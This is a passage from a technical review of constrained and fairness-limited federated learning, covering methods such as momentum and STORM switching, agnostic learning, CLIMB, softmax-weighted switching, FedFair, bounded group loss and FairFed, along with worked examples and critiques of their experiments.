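Upadhyay and colleagues extend the guarantees to weakly convex losses, which become convex after adding a large enough multiple of ‖w‖². Such a loss may have several local minima, so the proof no longer guarantees a model close to the best one. Instead, they compare each model w with the feasible model ŵ that minimises the loss plus a penalty on the squared distance from w. If w is close to ŵ, then w is near a feasible model that small changes can barely improve without breaking the limit. The average distance between w and ŵ over the loss rounds shrinks as T^(−1/8) with momentum and T^(−1/6) with STORM, so halving it takes 256 or 64 times as many rounds, respectively. The violation shrinks at the same rates as before. The extension requires Slater's condition and, unlike the convex analysis, doesn't cover compressed messages.

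### The breast cancer experiments

Upadhyay and colleagues tested the three estimates on Neyman-Pearson classification with the breast cancer data. They sampled six of 20 clients per round for 2,500 rounds. Each sampled client evaluated the constraint on a single example, so the server checked the constraint against its limit of 0.05 using six examples per round. For comparison, they ran a version in which all 20 clients evaluated the constraint on all their training data. They repeated the experiment with three random seeds.

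The model met the limit within 2,500 rounds with either momentum or STORM, but not with the direct estimate. With those two methods, the loss and constraint improved about as fast as in the full-information version, though with more variation between runs. The write-up doesn't report an advantage for STORM over momentum.

The sensitivity tests separately varied the batch size for constraint evaluation, the share of clients taking part and the degree of compression. Small batches and low participation clearly harmed the direct estimate, and harmed momentum and STORM much less. Compression made no noticeable difference to any of them, probably because clients keep what it removes from a message and add it to a later one.

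These results support averaging over rounds, but they provide little evidence about the effect of differences between clients' data. The clients again held evenly split data, so σ_pp reflected only chance differences. Changing the number of participants, m, doesn't isolate the effect of σ_pp either, because m divides both terms of V. The small batch was also an artificial restriction, since each client could have evaluated its constraint on all of its few relevant cases with almost no extra computation.

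The experiments used settings far from those in the theory. For 2,500 rounds, the theory suggests α = 0.02 for momentum and about 0.005 for STORM. The experiments used 0.35 for both, tuned from a short list. At that value, averaging reduces the typical error by only about half, and the lag is less than twice the change in G per round. This may be why momentum did well without STORM's correction. In the theory, steps are shorter with momentum and STORM than with the direct estimate, but the tuned steps were longer (1.5 against 1.0). Upadhyay and colleagues also set the switching tolerance to the limit itself, without the margin Γ that the proof requires. The experiments therefore show that mild averaging can work, but they don't test the predicted rates.

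### What STORM costs

STORM evaluates the constraint twice per example, once with the current model and once with the previous one. With the same number of evaluations, the direct estimate could use two examples per client, which would reduce its typical error from 0.22 to 0.17 in the earlier calculation. STORM also requires the client to have a copy of the previous model. A hospital can store one, but a phone that missed the last round has to download both models.

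*A Momentum-based Stochastic Algorithm for Linearly Constrained Nonconvex Optimization* (2026) points out that STORM-type gradient estimates generally need a second evaluation and a stronger smoothness assumption about individual samples. The version for constraints similarly requires the noise in an example's constraint value to change only gradually as the model changes. The logistic loss satisfies this requirement, but a count of wrong decisions doesn't, because a tiny change to the model can flip a decision and make the two measurements differ by a full error.

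In reinforcement learning, STORM's second evaluation, at the old policy, is harder because that policy would have visited different states. Upadhyay and colleagues left STORM out of their cart-pole experiment because reweighting the new policy's episodes to match the old policy's was too unstable. They could still use momentum because it needs only the current policy's episodes.

All three methods also sample two independent groups of clients per round. The first group evaluates the constraint, the server uses the result to decide which gradient to follow, and the second group computes that gradient. Using one group for both tasks could bias the updates. In the earlier example, 18 clients have a constraint value of −0.1 and two have a value of 1. With exact local values, a tolerance of 0.05 and the direct estimate, any group of six that includes either of those two clients exceeds the tolerance.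 If the same group also updated the model, the loss steps would come only from groups without those two clients, so their losses would never influence the model. Sampling a second group avoids this bias but requires the server to contact more clients.

### Limits of the guarantee

The constraint must be convex even when the loss isn't, which excludes most fairness limits on neural networks.

The proof also assumes a known bound on how much clients disagree. Some bound always exists in a finite federation, but it may be large. In the example with groups of 18 and two clients, the standard deviation between clients is 0.33, so an estimate from six exact local values still has a typical error of about 0.12. To set the tolerance as the proof requires, the server must know σ_pp and σ_val in advance, but it can only guess at σ_pp if it has never contacted most of its clients. The assumption also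 requires fair sampling, because averaging over rounds can otherwise miss a violation.

The revised analysis allows one gradient step per client per round, whereas the January version allowed E local steps. With more local steps, the model moves further between constraint evaluations, so momentum lags further behind and STORM's two measurements share less noise. The faster rates therefore don't yet apply to federated averaging as normally run, with many local steps.

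All three methods enforce only the average constraint, which can hold even when one client exceeds its limit, as in the earlier example of two clients with opposite constraints. Luo and colleagues' switching method for the every-client constraint uses fresh estimates in each round and has complexity of order 1/ε⁴ when all clients take part. Upadhyay and colleagues believe that their analysis of recursive estimates could reduce that complexity, but they haven't worked this out.

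## How can every client's limit be met?

To enforce a limit at every client, the server has to react to each client's value instead of the average. It can do so by changing how much weight it gives each client's update.

### Minimising the loss of the worst mixture

Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, worried that the clients who train a model may not resemble the people who use it. For example, the training data might come mostly from expensive phones owned by software engineers, while most users have other phones. Since the server doesn't know the future mix of users, they minimise the loss for the worst possible mix:

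minimise over w:  max_q Σ q_i f_i(w),  where q_i ≥ 0 and Σ q_i = 1.

Here q_i is client i's share of the mixture. A weighted average can't exceed its largest term, and it equals that term when the client with the largest loss has all the weight. The objective is therefore the largest client loss, max_i f_i(w). Training updates w to lower the mixture's loss and q to raise it, so weight moves towards the clients with the highest losses under the current model.

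If every client has the same cap r on its loss, the model that minimises the largest client loss meets all the limits whenever any model can. If the caps differ, the server can instead minimise the largest value of f_i(w) − r_i. However, this objective keeps favouring the worst client even after that client is within its cap. It also doesn't cover problems like Neyman-Pearson classification, where the limit applies to a different quantity from the one being minimised.

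Mohri and colleagues prove with a small example that training on the average can leave the worst client with an unnecessarily high loss. Two clients always see the same input. The label is always 1 at client 1, and is 1 with probability 0.5 at client 2. Training on the average cross-entropy loss gives label 1 a probability of 0.75, with losses of 0.29 at client 1 and 0.84 at client 2. Agnostic learning gives label 1 a probability of 0.5, with a loss of 0.69 at both clients. More data wouldn't change these figures, because the calculation already uses the true distributions. The worst loss falls by 0.14, but client 1's loss more than doubles and the average rises from 0.56 to 0.69.

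### Limiting how far a client can fall behind

Shen, Cervino and colleagues (2022), in *An Agnostic Approach to Federated Learning with Class Imbalance*, keep the average loss as the objective and add a limit for each client:

minimise f̄(w)  subject to  f_i(w) − f̄(w) ≤ c for every client i.

Here f̄ is the average of the client losses and c is a fixed margin. The algorithm, CLIMB, is meant for federations in which some classes are rare overall. Such a class can still be the most common one at a particular client, and privacy may prevent the server from finding out which class is rare. The constraint avoids this problem because it needs only the clients' losses.

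With a multiplier λ_i for each client, scaled by 1/n for convenience, the Lagrangian is

(1/n) Σ f_i + (1/n) Σ λ_i (f_i − f̄ − c).

Write λ̄ for the mean of the multipliers. The terms that contain f̄ add up to −λ̄f̄, which equals −(1/n) Σ λ̄f_i. Collecting everything that multiplies f_i gives

(1/n) Σ (1 + λ_i − λ̄) f_i − λ̄c.

The last term doesn't depend on w, so for fixed multipliers the problem is ordinary federated learning with client weights 1 + λ_i − λ̄, which always average to one. The constraint therefore becomes a rule for weighting clients during aggregation. In the simplest version, one round runs as follows.

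1. Each client reports its loss f_i(w), then trains on its own data as usual.
2. The server combines the clients' updates with weights (1 + λ_i − λ̄)/n.
3. The server sets each λ_i to max(0, λ_i + κ(f_i(w) − f̄(w) − c)).

Weighting the updates has the same effect as weighting the losses when clients take one local step, but client drift makes the two differ when they take more.

Suppose three clients have a loss of 0.2 and a fourth has a loss of 1.0, with c = 0.1 and κ = 1. The average is 0.4, so the fourth client is over its limit by 0.5. Its multiplier rises from 0 to 0.5, which makes its weight 1.375 and the others' weights 0.875. If the losses stayed the same for nine rounds, the multiplier would reach 4.5 and the other three weights would be −0.125, so training would favour higher losses for those three clients.

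Negative weights are possible because a client can also meet a relative limit when the other clients get worse. Suppose f_1(w) = 1 + w² and f_2(w) = 4w². Both losses are lowest at w = 0, where they are 1 and 0, but client 1 is then 0.5 above the average. With a margin of 0.2, the best allowed models have w² = 0.2. The losses there are 1.2 and 0.8, so the limit makes both clients worse off. The multiplier on client 1 is 10/3 and client 2's weight is −2/3. Agnostic learning would keep w = 0. A fixed cap on each client's loss also avoids the problem, because the client weights are 1 + λ_i and can't be negative.

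Shen and colleagues tested CLIMB with various degrees of heterogeneity and class imbalance. It considerably improved performance on the minority class without lowering overall accuracy, and did much better than earlier methods. The gain was largest when every client held data from only one class. This fits the derivation, because in that case limiting each client's loss also limits each class's loss, and raising a client's weight raises the weight of its class.

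Client limits help a rare class only if that class is concentrated at some clients. Suppose 95% of every client's examples belong to a common class with a loss of 0.05, and 5% belong to a rare class with a loss of 2. Every client then has a loss of about 0.15, so no client is above the average and CLIMB changes nothing.

In the master's thesis *A Comparative Analysis Of Algorithms To Address The Imbalanced Dataset Problem*, Durán González (2025) retested CLIMB on CIFAR-10 with clients that differed in their labels, their amounts of data, or both. CLIMB outperformed two other methods for class imbalance in all three cases, although one of them, which infers the class distribution from the test data, converged faster. This is useful independent support, but it covers only one dataset.

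Some newer methods deal with rare classes inside each client instead. In *Class-Grouped Normalized Momentum and Faster Hyperparameter Exploration to Tackle Class Imbalance*, each client sorts its classes into groups and scales every group's accumulated gradient to the same length, so that common classes don't dominate the update. This could help in the 95/5 example, where CLIMB has no effect, but it doesn't cap any client's loss.

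### Softmax-weighted switching

Luo and colleagues combine a worst-client objective with a worst-client constraint:

minimise max_i f_i(w)  subject to  max_i g_i(w) ≤ 0.

These methods avoid multipliers, which become outdated when clients miss rounds, and instead switch between loss steps and constraint steps, as FedSGM does. The simplest version would follow only the worst client's gradient. But when several clients are almost equally bad, noise can change which one looks worst from round to round, and the updates then alternate between favouring one client's limit and another's.

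The method therefore spreads the weight with a softmax. Client i's weight and the server's overall constraint score are

q_i = exp(τg_i) / Σ_j exp(τg_j)  and  S = Σ q_i g_i.

The sharpness τ (α in the original notation) controls how much of the weight goes to the worst clients. The table shows three clients with constraint values of 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2.

| τ | Weights | Score S |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.067 (the mean) |
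| 1 | 0.412, 0.338, 0.250 | 0.107 |
| 10 | 0.876, 0.118, 0.006 | 0.273 |
| 100 | 1.000, 0.000, 0.000 | 0.300 (the maximum) |

*Cross-device Federated Learning for Mobile Health Diagnostics* (2023) had already used softmax weights, with no separate constraint, to combine clients' models for detecting COVID-19. Unhealthy people were rare in the data, so the shared model tended to have higher losses on their phones, and the softmax gave those phones more weight.

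The score is never above the true maximum, and it is at most (ln n)/τ below it. To see this, take the logarithm of the formula for q_i, which gives τg_i = ln q_i + ln Σ_j exp(τg_j). Averaging both sides with the weights q_i gives

τS = ln Σ_j exp(τg_j) + Σ q_i ln q_i.

The first term on the right is at least τ max_i g_i, and the second is at least −ln n. With three clients and τ = 10, the gap is at most 0.11, and in the table it is 0.027.

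Because the score can be too low, the server compares it with a threshold below the tolerance ε. If each client's measurement is within N of its true value, then

max_i g_i(w) ≤ S + (ln n)/τ + N.

The theorems use a threshold of ε/2 and choose τ and the batch size so that the other two terms add up to at most ε/2. For 20 clients, a softmax gap of at most 0.025 requires τ to be about 120. The constants in the theory are hard to estimate, so Luo and colleagues used a threshold of ε/1.1 for their cancer experiment. This is safe if the remaining errors total at most a tenth of that threshold.

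One round has five steps.

1. The server samples m clients and sends them the model w.
2. Each client measures f_i(w) and g_i(w) on a batch of its data and reports both numbers.
3. The server computes S from the sampled clients. It tells them to follow the loss if S is within the threshold, and the constraint otherwise.
4. Each client takes E local steps on the chosen function and returns the average direction of those steps.
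5. The server adds up these directions, using softmax weights based on the losses in a loss round and on the constraint values in a constraint round. It then moves the model by η times the result.

The final model is the average of the models from the loss rounds. The extra messages are tiny, but clients have to wait for the server's decision before they start training.

When clients return an average direction, the server's step stays about the same length for any E. In Luo and colleagues' cancer tests, changing E had little effect on training. In the FedSGM tests on the same dataset, where local steps add up, the constraint value swung more widely as E grew. This difference supports the simpler explanation that the swings grow because the model moves further between checks, but the two methods also differ in other ways.

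### The cost of watching the maximum

When the losses and constraints are convex and every client takes part, the method needs on the order of 1/ε² rounds and 1/ε² examples per evaluation, ignoring logarithmic factors. The total number of examples is therefore of order 1/ε⁴, so halving ε requires about 16 times as many. Lan and Zhou's switching method for a single machine needs a total of the same order. The new analysis improves on theirs only in how the total depends on the allowed probability of failure.

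The batches have to be large because noise biases the largest measurement upward. Suppose 20 clients all have a true constraint value of 0, and each measures it with a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The mean of their reports is unbiased, but the largest report averages about 0.19. With a threshold of 0.05, the server would detect a violation in more than 99.9% of rounds, although every client is within its limit. Averaging each client's measurement over more examples reduces this bias.

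A sharper softmax has a cost as well. Luo and colleagues illustrate it with two clients whose losses are w and −w, so that the larger loss is |w| and the best model is w = 0. The softmax-weighted step is

w ← w − η tanh(τw).

If ητ is at most 1, the model approaches zero smoothly. Between 1 and 2, it jumps from one side of zero to the other but still converges. Above 2, it ends up jumping for ever between two points, one on each side. The theory's lower limit on τ corresponds to ητ ≥ 0.35 here, which leaves a usable range of 0.35 to 1 for ητ. The guarantee can still hold at larger values because it applies to the average of many models, in which jumps in opposite directions largely cancel. A federation that deploys the last model doesn't benefit from this averaging.

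### If the worst client is absent

Under partial participation, the server can compute the maximum only over the clients it sampled. If ten of 20 clients take part in each round, any one client is absent from half of the rounds. If that client is the only one over its limit, the server takes loss steps in those rounds. With millions of phones, the server might never sample the worst one.

Luo and colleagues therefore assume that the worst client is never far from the rest. There must be some spread b such that, for every distance t up to b, at least a fraction t/b of the clients have values within t of the worst client's. If b = 0.4, at least a quarter of the clients must be within 0.1 of the worst. This must hold for both the losses and the constraint values, and for every model that training could produce along the way. A limit on the variance between clients wouldn't be enough, because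 if clients' values follow a normal distribution, the gap between the worst client and a typical one keeps growing as more clients join.

Sampling then adds an error of order

b / (n |ln(1 − m/n)|),

which is roughly b/m when m is a small part of n. Suppose half of 20 clients take part in each round. If their values are spread evenly from −0.1 to 1, b is about 1.2 and the error term is 0.08. If 19 clients are at −0.1 and one is at 1, b has to be 22 and the error term is 1.6, which is more than the whole distance between the clients. The theorem's constants multiply both figures by about 26 for a 5% chance of failure. So the guarantee is weakest when a single client is far worse off than the others, which is exactly when an every-client constraint matters most. In the cancer tests, too, lower participation made it harder to keep every client within its limit.

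Mohri and colleagues suggest grouping clients into clusters when there are very many. The server could sample some phones from each of, say, 20 clusters in every round, so every round would include the worst cluster. However, the limit would apply to the average within each cluster, so one phone could still be far over it.

### The classification experiments

In Luo and colleagues' Neyman-Pearson test on the breast cancer data, fewer than half of each client's roughly 23 training cases were from class 1, so the limit of 0.1 on the class-1 loss allowed a client to misclassify at most one of them. As described earlier, the method outperformed the penalty and primal-dual baselines. It did so both when all 20 clients took part with E = 1 and when ten took part with E = 5. The paper reports these results only as curves, without final values, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge.

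The more informative comparison was with ordinary switching on the average constraint, which met the average limit but consistently left the worst client over its own. The clients' data were evenly split, so chance differences between small groups of patients were enough to cause this. Deliberately splitting the data unevenly would probably widen the gap, but the experiment didn't test that.

The test also provides little evidence about the benefit of the softmax. With τ = 6,400, a client whose value is just 0.001 below the worst gets about 1/600 of the worst client's weight, so the method was very close to using a hard maximum. Smaller values of τ lowered the loss more easily but didn't keep the worst client within its limit.

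The fair classification test used the Adult census records, ten clients and a neural network with 6,529 parameters. Five clients took part in each of 500 rounds, with E = 2 and a demographic parity limit of 0.05. With τ = 1, the method converged faster than the penalty and primal-dual baselines for the same number of gradient evaluations. Luo and colleagues stress that the method needed no careful tuning, whereas they had to choose the penalty weight from four values between 0.1 and 100.

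That comparison has two weaknesses. The first is that the primal-dual baseline's multiplier could hardly fall, as on the cancer data. It started at 10 and, with one update per round, could drop by at most 0.25 over the whole run.

More importantly, the server combined the group averages from all sampled clients and computed a single parity gap from them, instead of using each client's own gap. The constraint was therefore pooled over the sampled clients. As in the earlier 70/30 example, a pooled gap can be zero while every client's own gap is large. Even if the server had used the local gaps, τ = 1 would have been too low to protect every client. With one client at a gap of 18 points and four at zero, the score is 0.041, below the limit of 0.05. The experiment shows that the method can train a neural network under a fairness limit, but not that it makes the network fair at every client. Luo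 and colleagues also ran a cart-pole test, which the section on reinforcement learning covers.

### Noisy clients and hard clients

Worst-client methods can give one client control over the shared model. In Mohri and colleagues' example, client 2's labels are as random as coin flips, so no model can bring its loss below 0.69. Agnostic learning still raises client 1's loss from 0.29 to 0.69 to help client 2 reach that minimum. Mislabelled data would have the same effect. The server receives only a high loss value, which could come from bad labels, a difficult task or people whom the model serves badly.

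One remedy is to minimise a superquantile objective, which is the average loss over the share θ of clients with the highest losses, instead of the single highest loss. With 20 clients and θ = 20%, it averages the four highest losses, so a noisy client among them gets a quarter of the weight instead of all of it. This is the same as agnostic learning with a cap of 1/(θn) on each q_i. In experiments, a federated version had average errors similar to those of standard methods and lower errors in the tail.

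The constraint can also use a superquantile, such as the average of the four largest values among 20 clients, instead of the maximum. If that average is at most zero, the smallest of the four values is also at most zero, and so are the other 16. At most three clients can therefore exceed their limits. They can exceed them by any amount unless the other values in the tail have a lower bound, because values far below zero can offset a large violation.

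*Communication-Efficient Federated Group Distributionally Robust Optimization* softens the worst case differently, by adding a term φ(q) that regularises the client weights q. If φ is ρ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the weights from uniform, the best weights are a softmax of the losses with sharpness 1/ρ. The softmax in Luo and colleagues' method can therefore be read as a compromise between the average client and the worst one. *FedTilt* (2025) addresses noise more directly, using adjustable "tilts" to even out performance across clients and across the classes within each client while limiting the influence of persistent outliers.

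These methods reduce the harm a noisy client can do, but they give up part of the protection that the every-client constraint was meant to provide. The loss alone doesn't distinguish a hospital with unusual patients from one with bad labels, so a federation would have to check a client's data locally before reducing its weight.

### Are losses comparable between clients?

A client can have a higher loss because its data is harder, even when the shared model treats it no worse than other clients. A natural correction is to compare clients by their excess loss, which is a client's loss minus the lowest loss that any model could achieve on its data. In Mohri and colleagues' example, the lowest possible losses are 0 for client 1 and 0.69 for client 2.

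| What training minimises | Probability of label 1 | Losses | Excess losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.75 | 0.29, 0.84 | 0.29, 0.14 |
| Largest loss | 0.50 | 0.69, 0.69 | 0.69, 0.00 |
| Largest excess loss | 0.80 | 0.22, 0.92 | 0.22, 0.22 |

Compared with training on the average, the two worst-client rules move the model in opposite directions. Client 2 is worse off by raw loss, while client 1 is worse off by excess loss because the model could predict its labels perfectly but doesn't. Raw loss is more relevant when the loss stands for a harm such as missed cancers, since a high error rate still harms patients at a hospital with difficult cases, even if no model could do better. Excess loss is more relevant when judging whether a client gains enough from joining the federation.

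Excess loss is also hard to measure. A client with 23 cases can often fit them perfectly, which makes its lowest possible loss look like zero even when its patients are hard to diagnose. The server would have to trust the lowest loss each client reports, and a client that understated it would receive more weight.

A client's weight also depends on whether its loss is a total or an average. *Cross-device Federated Learning for Mobile Health Diagnostics* defines a client's loss as the total over its data. Taken literally, this definition gives a loss of 10 to a phone with 20 recordings and an average loss of 0.5, and a loss of 5 to a phone with 10 equally difficult recordings. The softmax then gives the first phone about 148 times as much weight. Using average losses removes this effect.

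This problem affects constraints less than it affects objectives. Multiplying g_i by ten doesn't change which models meet client i's limit, so the feasible set stays the same. But it does change which client the server treats as worst, and therefore the direction of the constraint steps. Clients should therefore agree on common units, or divide each violation by the size they would consider serious. If their tasks differ in difficulty, they can also keep the average loss as the objective, as He and colleagues do, and use the every-client constraint only for the limits that matter.

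Each client's limit must still be attainable. If client 2 in the example required a loss of at most 0.6, no model could satisfy it, because no model can bring the loss on its random labels below 0.69. With accurate measurements and a tight enough threshold, softmax-weighted switching would then take constraint steps in every round. It would never lower the loss for anyone, and it would have no loss rounds from which to compute a final model. Giving client 2 its own model wouldn't be enough, so the federation would have to relax the limit to about 0.7.

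## How are group fairness limits enforced across clients?

Group fairness limits apply to groups of people, whose members may be spread across every client, rather than to clients themselves, as the limits in the previous section do. A federation can enforce a fairness limit during training, through the weights it gives to clients' updates, or by adjusting the finished model's decisions. All three methods need information about people's group membership, which is often what clients most want to protect.

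### Computing a pooled gap

The server can compute the pooled demographic parity gap from each client's group totals, as an earlier section explained. During training, clients replace the counts of accepted people with sums of predicted probabilities. If client i's sums for groups p and u are S_i^p and S_i^u, and N_p and N_u are the groups' total sizes across all clients, the signed pooled gap is

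D(w) = Σ d_i(w),  where  d_i(w) = S_i^p / N_p − S_i^u / N_u.

The table shows an example with two clients.

| | Client 1 | Client 2 | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group p: people, average probability | 90, 0.70 | 10, 0.20 | 100, 0.65 |
| Group u: people, average probability | 10, 0.60 | 90, 0.40 | 100, 0.42 |
| Own gap | +0.10 | −0.20 | +0.23 |
| Contribution d_i | +0.57 | −0.34 | +0.23 |

The contributions add up to the pooled gap, whereas no weighted average of the clients' own gaps is that large.

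The limit caps |D| at δ. The absolute value of a sum, here 0.23, is generally not the sum of the absolute values, here 0.91, so a client can't determine from its own data which way to change d_i. Client 2, for example, favours group u. If training closed that client's gap by lowering its predictions for group u to 0.20, the pooled average for group u would fall to 0.24 and the pooled gap would grow from 0.23 to 0.41. The server therefore has to compute D first and send its sign to the clients. Each client can then compute its share of the gradient, which is ∇d_i if D is positive and −∇d_i if D is negative.

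Another solution is to replace |D| ≤ δ with two limits, D ≤ δ and −D ≤ δ. The left side of each is a sum of client terms, so a multiplier method for average constraints can handle both.

The server needs only totals, so the clients can use secure aggregation, a protocol that reveals the sum of their numbers but not the individual values. This protects clients less when there are few of them. If two hospitals take part and both learn the totals, each can subtract its own numbers to get the other's.

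### Bounding the average of local gaps

An early training method came from Chu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *FedFair*. It limits a difference in loss between two groups among people with the same true label, such as women and men who earn over $50,000. Each client computes its own loss gap D_i, and the constraint is

| (1/n) Σ D_i(w) | ≤ δ.

The method splits the fairness limit into two and enforces each with its own multiplier, using the usual update for an average constraint. It also shrinks both multipliers slightly in each round to speed up convergence. With the published settings, a limit with multiplier λ therefore settles at a violation of 0.001λ instead of zero. Each client takes one step per round and sends the server D_i, the gradient of D_i and the gradient of its loss. The server can see from D_i which group the model serves worse at that client, although Chu and colleagues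 argue that what clients send reveals nothing about the distribution of their data.

They also tested a variant that requires |D_i| ≤ δ at every client. The guarantee for the average D_i covers this variant too, because if every D_i is between −δ and δ, so is their average. The variant's guarantee for new people is therefore not weaker, as they argued it was. For example, suppose each D_i estimates the true gap with a standard deviation of 0.1, and there are 50 clients. By Chebyshev's inequality, the average is within 0.05 of the true gap with a probability of at least 92%, although the inequality gives no useful bound for a single client's estimate. The variant's weakness is that noise in 50 small datasets can leave few or no models that meet all 50 limits.

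The proofs of both guarantees are incomplete. They use Chebyshev's inequality, which applies to a model chosen before anyone looks at the data, but training chooses a model because its estimated gap is small on those data. The true gap can therefore exceed the bound.

In the main experiment, Chu and colleagues divided 40,000 Adult records at random among 50 clients and tested on another 5,222. They measured the gap between women and men in how often the model correctly identified high earners. With logistic regression, federated averaging had an accuracy of 83% and a gap of 17 points. FedFair cut the gap to 3 points at the same accuracy, while the variant left it at 14. Calibrated equalised odds, a method applied to the finished model separately at each client, gave a gap of 4 points but lowered accuracy to 80%. FedFair helped less with a neural network on a small dataset about drug use,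 where it reduced the gap only from 15 points to 13.

Both the theory and the experiments assume that all clients draw their data from the same distribution. When the distributions differ, the average of local gaps can be far from the pooled gap. In the two-client example, the average is −5 points, which would just pass a 5-point limit, although the pooled gap is 23 points. Replacing each D_i with a contribution like d_i, computed from losses, would fix this without changing the rest of the algorithm. But it would require the groups' total sizes, and Chu and colleagues rejected measures that need such information because they considered it private.

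### Capping each group's loss

Another drawback of a gap limit is that it's usually not convex, even when the loss is. Suppose group p has loss w² and group u has loss 4(w − 1)². The losses are equal at w = 2/3 (both 0.44) and at w = 2 (both 4). A limit of 0.1 on the gap allows a narrow range of w around each of these points and nothing in between. An algorithm that starts at w = 3 and moves downhill will stop near w = 2, where the two groups' losses are nearly equal but about nine times as high as they are near w = 2/3.

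*Fair Federated Learning via Bounded Group Loss* (Hu, Wu and Smith, 2022) avoids this by capping each group's average loss at r. In the example, a cap of 0.5 allows only the models between about 0.65 and 0.71. If the loss is convex, each cap is a convex constraint. The caps also don't reward making predictions worse for one group just to match another whose outcomes are harder to predict. A stricter version caps the average loss for each combination of group and true label.

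The server keeps a score θ_a for each group a and turns the scores into multipliers:

λ_a = B exp(θ_a) / (1 + Σ_b exp(θ_b)).

The sum runs over all groups, and B limits the total weight on the constraints. For a fixed set of multipliers, the clients run federated averaging on the loss plus the weighted group losses. The server then raises the score of each group that is over its cap and lowers the other scores. For example, with two groups, p and u, B = 10 and both scores at zero, each multiplier is 3.3. If group p is 0.2 over its cap, group u is 0.1 under, and the step size is 5, the scores become 1 and −0.5, and the multipliers become 6.3 and 1.4. The method returns the average of the models from all rounds.

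Each client sends the server its model update and its contribution to each group's loss. The server uses only the sum of these contributions, so secure aggregation could hide the individual values.

For strongly convex, smooth losses, Hu and colleagues prove that if some model meets every cap, the final model exceeds no cap by more than (M + 2ν)/B on the training data. M is the largest possible average loss, and ν measures how far the algorithm is from having converged. With M = 1 and ν close to zero, B = 20 gives a bound of about 0.05. If the violation is larger than the bound, the algorithm returns no model, which is a sign that the caps may be impossible to meet. A larger B tightens the bound but requires more rounds.

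They also bound the additional violation on new people, but the sampling term in that bound is too optimistic. It shrinks in proportion to √n/m_a, where n is the number of clients and m_a is the number of training examples from group a. Even for one fixed model, the average of m_a losses typically misses the true mean by an amount proportional to 1/√m_a, which is much larger than √n/m_a when clients hold many examples each. For losses between 0 and 1, two groups and 95% confidence, the usual bound on this error is about 0.15 for a group of 100 people and 0.015 for a group of 10,000. The guarantee is therefore weakest for the smallest groups, which often need the cap most. A further term accounts for choosing the model with the same data.

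The experiments used employment records from the American Community Survey split by state, criminal records from the COMPAS dataset, and photographs of celebrities. The last two had artificially uneven splits. On all three datasets, the method had a lower loss for the worst group and a lower overall error than federated averaging. Capping group losses pooled across clients worked better than capping them at each client. On the employment and criminal records, the method roughly matched or beat FedFair and two other methods on demographic parity and equal opportunity, although it doesn't limit either directly. However, Hu and colleagues chose the settings for this comparison using the test data, which favours methods with more settings to tune.

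### The 2026 switching experiment

Upadhyay and colleagues used switching to limit the parity gap itself. They trained a neural network on their ten-client split of the Adult data and limited the pooled gap in predicted probabilities to 0.05. In each of 500 rounds, the server estimated this gap from 128 examples from each of five clients.

The comparison included a full-information version of switching, federated averaging with a penalty, and IPP-ConEx, an established method for constrained problems with all the data in one place. Switching with momentum or STORM reached the lowest loss while staying within the limit, and lowered the loss about as fast as the full-information version. Direct switching, federated averaging with a penalty, and IPP-ConEx were too conservative and ended with higher losses. Upadhyay and colleagues attribute this to noisy constraint estimates in direct switching,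 and to poorly chosen penalty weights and multipliers in the other two methods.

The absolute value may explain why noise makes direct switching cautious here, whereas it led to violations in the cancer experiment. If the true gap is zero and the sampled estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05, the absolute value of the estimate averages 0.04 and exceeds the limit in 32% of rounds. The signed estimate would exceed a one-sided limit in only 16%. Applying momentum to the absolute values makes the estimate steadier but leaves its average at 0.04. Averaging the signed gaps over rounds before taking the absolute value would remove most of this bias. The bias is also small when the true gap is large compared with the noise.

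The experiment shows that switching can work on problems its theory doesn't cover, since the theory requires an average of convex client constraints, but it doesn't establish switching as the best federated method for fairness. Upadhyay and colleagues say they had no established federated baseline, but FedFair and bounded group loss had been available for years. Either would have been a more informative comparison than a simple penalty.

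### Changing the aggregation weights

Ezzeldin, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *FairFed*, leave the training objective to the clients and change how the server combines their models. Each client first applies a fairness method of its choice to its own data, such as giving more weight to examples from under-represented combinations of group and label. The server then favours clients whose own gap is close to the pooled gap. With F_i for client i's gap, F for the pooled gap and q_i for the client's weight, the rule is

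Δ_i = |F − F_i|,

q_i ← q_i − β(Δ_i − Δ̄).

Here Δ̄ is the average of the Δ_i, and β controls how fast the weights change. Each client's weight starts in proportion to its amount of data, and the weights always add up to one because the changes sum to zero.

Suppose three clients have weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 and gaps of −0.10, −0.20 and 0, and the pooled gap is −0.10. The differences Δ_i are 0, 0.10 and 0.10, with an average of 0.067. With β = 1, the new weights are 0.567, 0.217 and 0.217. The third client, where the model is perfectly fair, loses as much weight as the second, where the gap is twice the pooled one. If the gaps stayed the same, both weights would become negative in the eighth round.

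The example shows that the rule favours clients for resembling the whole federation, not for being fair. It assumes that these clients' local corrections will also suit the pooled data. The rule doesn't cap the gap or guarantee that it will shrink. FairFed's advantage is privacy. Secure aggregation supplies every total it needs, so the server learns the group statistics and the gap for the whole federation, but no single client's gap or weight.

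Ezzeldin and colleagues tested the method with logistic regression on the Adult data. They used a Dirichlet distribution to divide women and men unevenly among the clients, with α = 0.1 as the most skewed setting. The gaps below are in percentage points, and negative values mean the model favours men.

| Method | Accuracy | Equal opportunity gap | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 83.5% | −17.4 | −17.6 |
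| Best purely local correction | 83.1% | 5.2 | −10.7 |
| Reweighting from pooled counts | 83.4% | −3.0 | −12.3 |
| FedFB (server reweights groups) | 82.5% | −1.9 | −9.3 |
| FairFed with local reweighting | 83.0% | −1.7 | −11.6 |

FairFed improved clearly on purely local correction but only very slightly on FedFB. It had no advantage over local reweighting when clients had nearly identical data distributions. The parity gap stayed above 11 points because FairFed was tracking equal opportunity rather than parity.

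The equal opportunity figures are averages of signed gaps over 20 runs, so gaps in opposite directions can cancel out, as they can between clients. Averages of the absolute gaps would have been more informative.

A more realistic test used census records from all 50 American states and Puerto Rico, with one client for each. The equal opportunity gap between white and non-white people was −6.2 points with federated averaging, −6.6 with local reweighting and −5.0 with FairFed, while accuracy stayed at about 80%. This supports the claim that local correction can fail when clients differ, but FairFed's improvement was small.

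### Adjusting decisions after training

A federation can also leave the trained model alone and change the cut-off at which a probability becomes a positive decision. In LoGoFair, Zhang and colleagues derive the most accurate classifier that meets a pooled limit and a limit at every client. For demographic parity, it accepts a person from group k at client i if their probability of a positive label is at least

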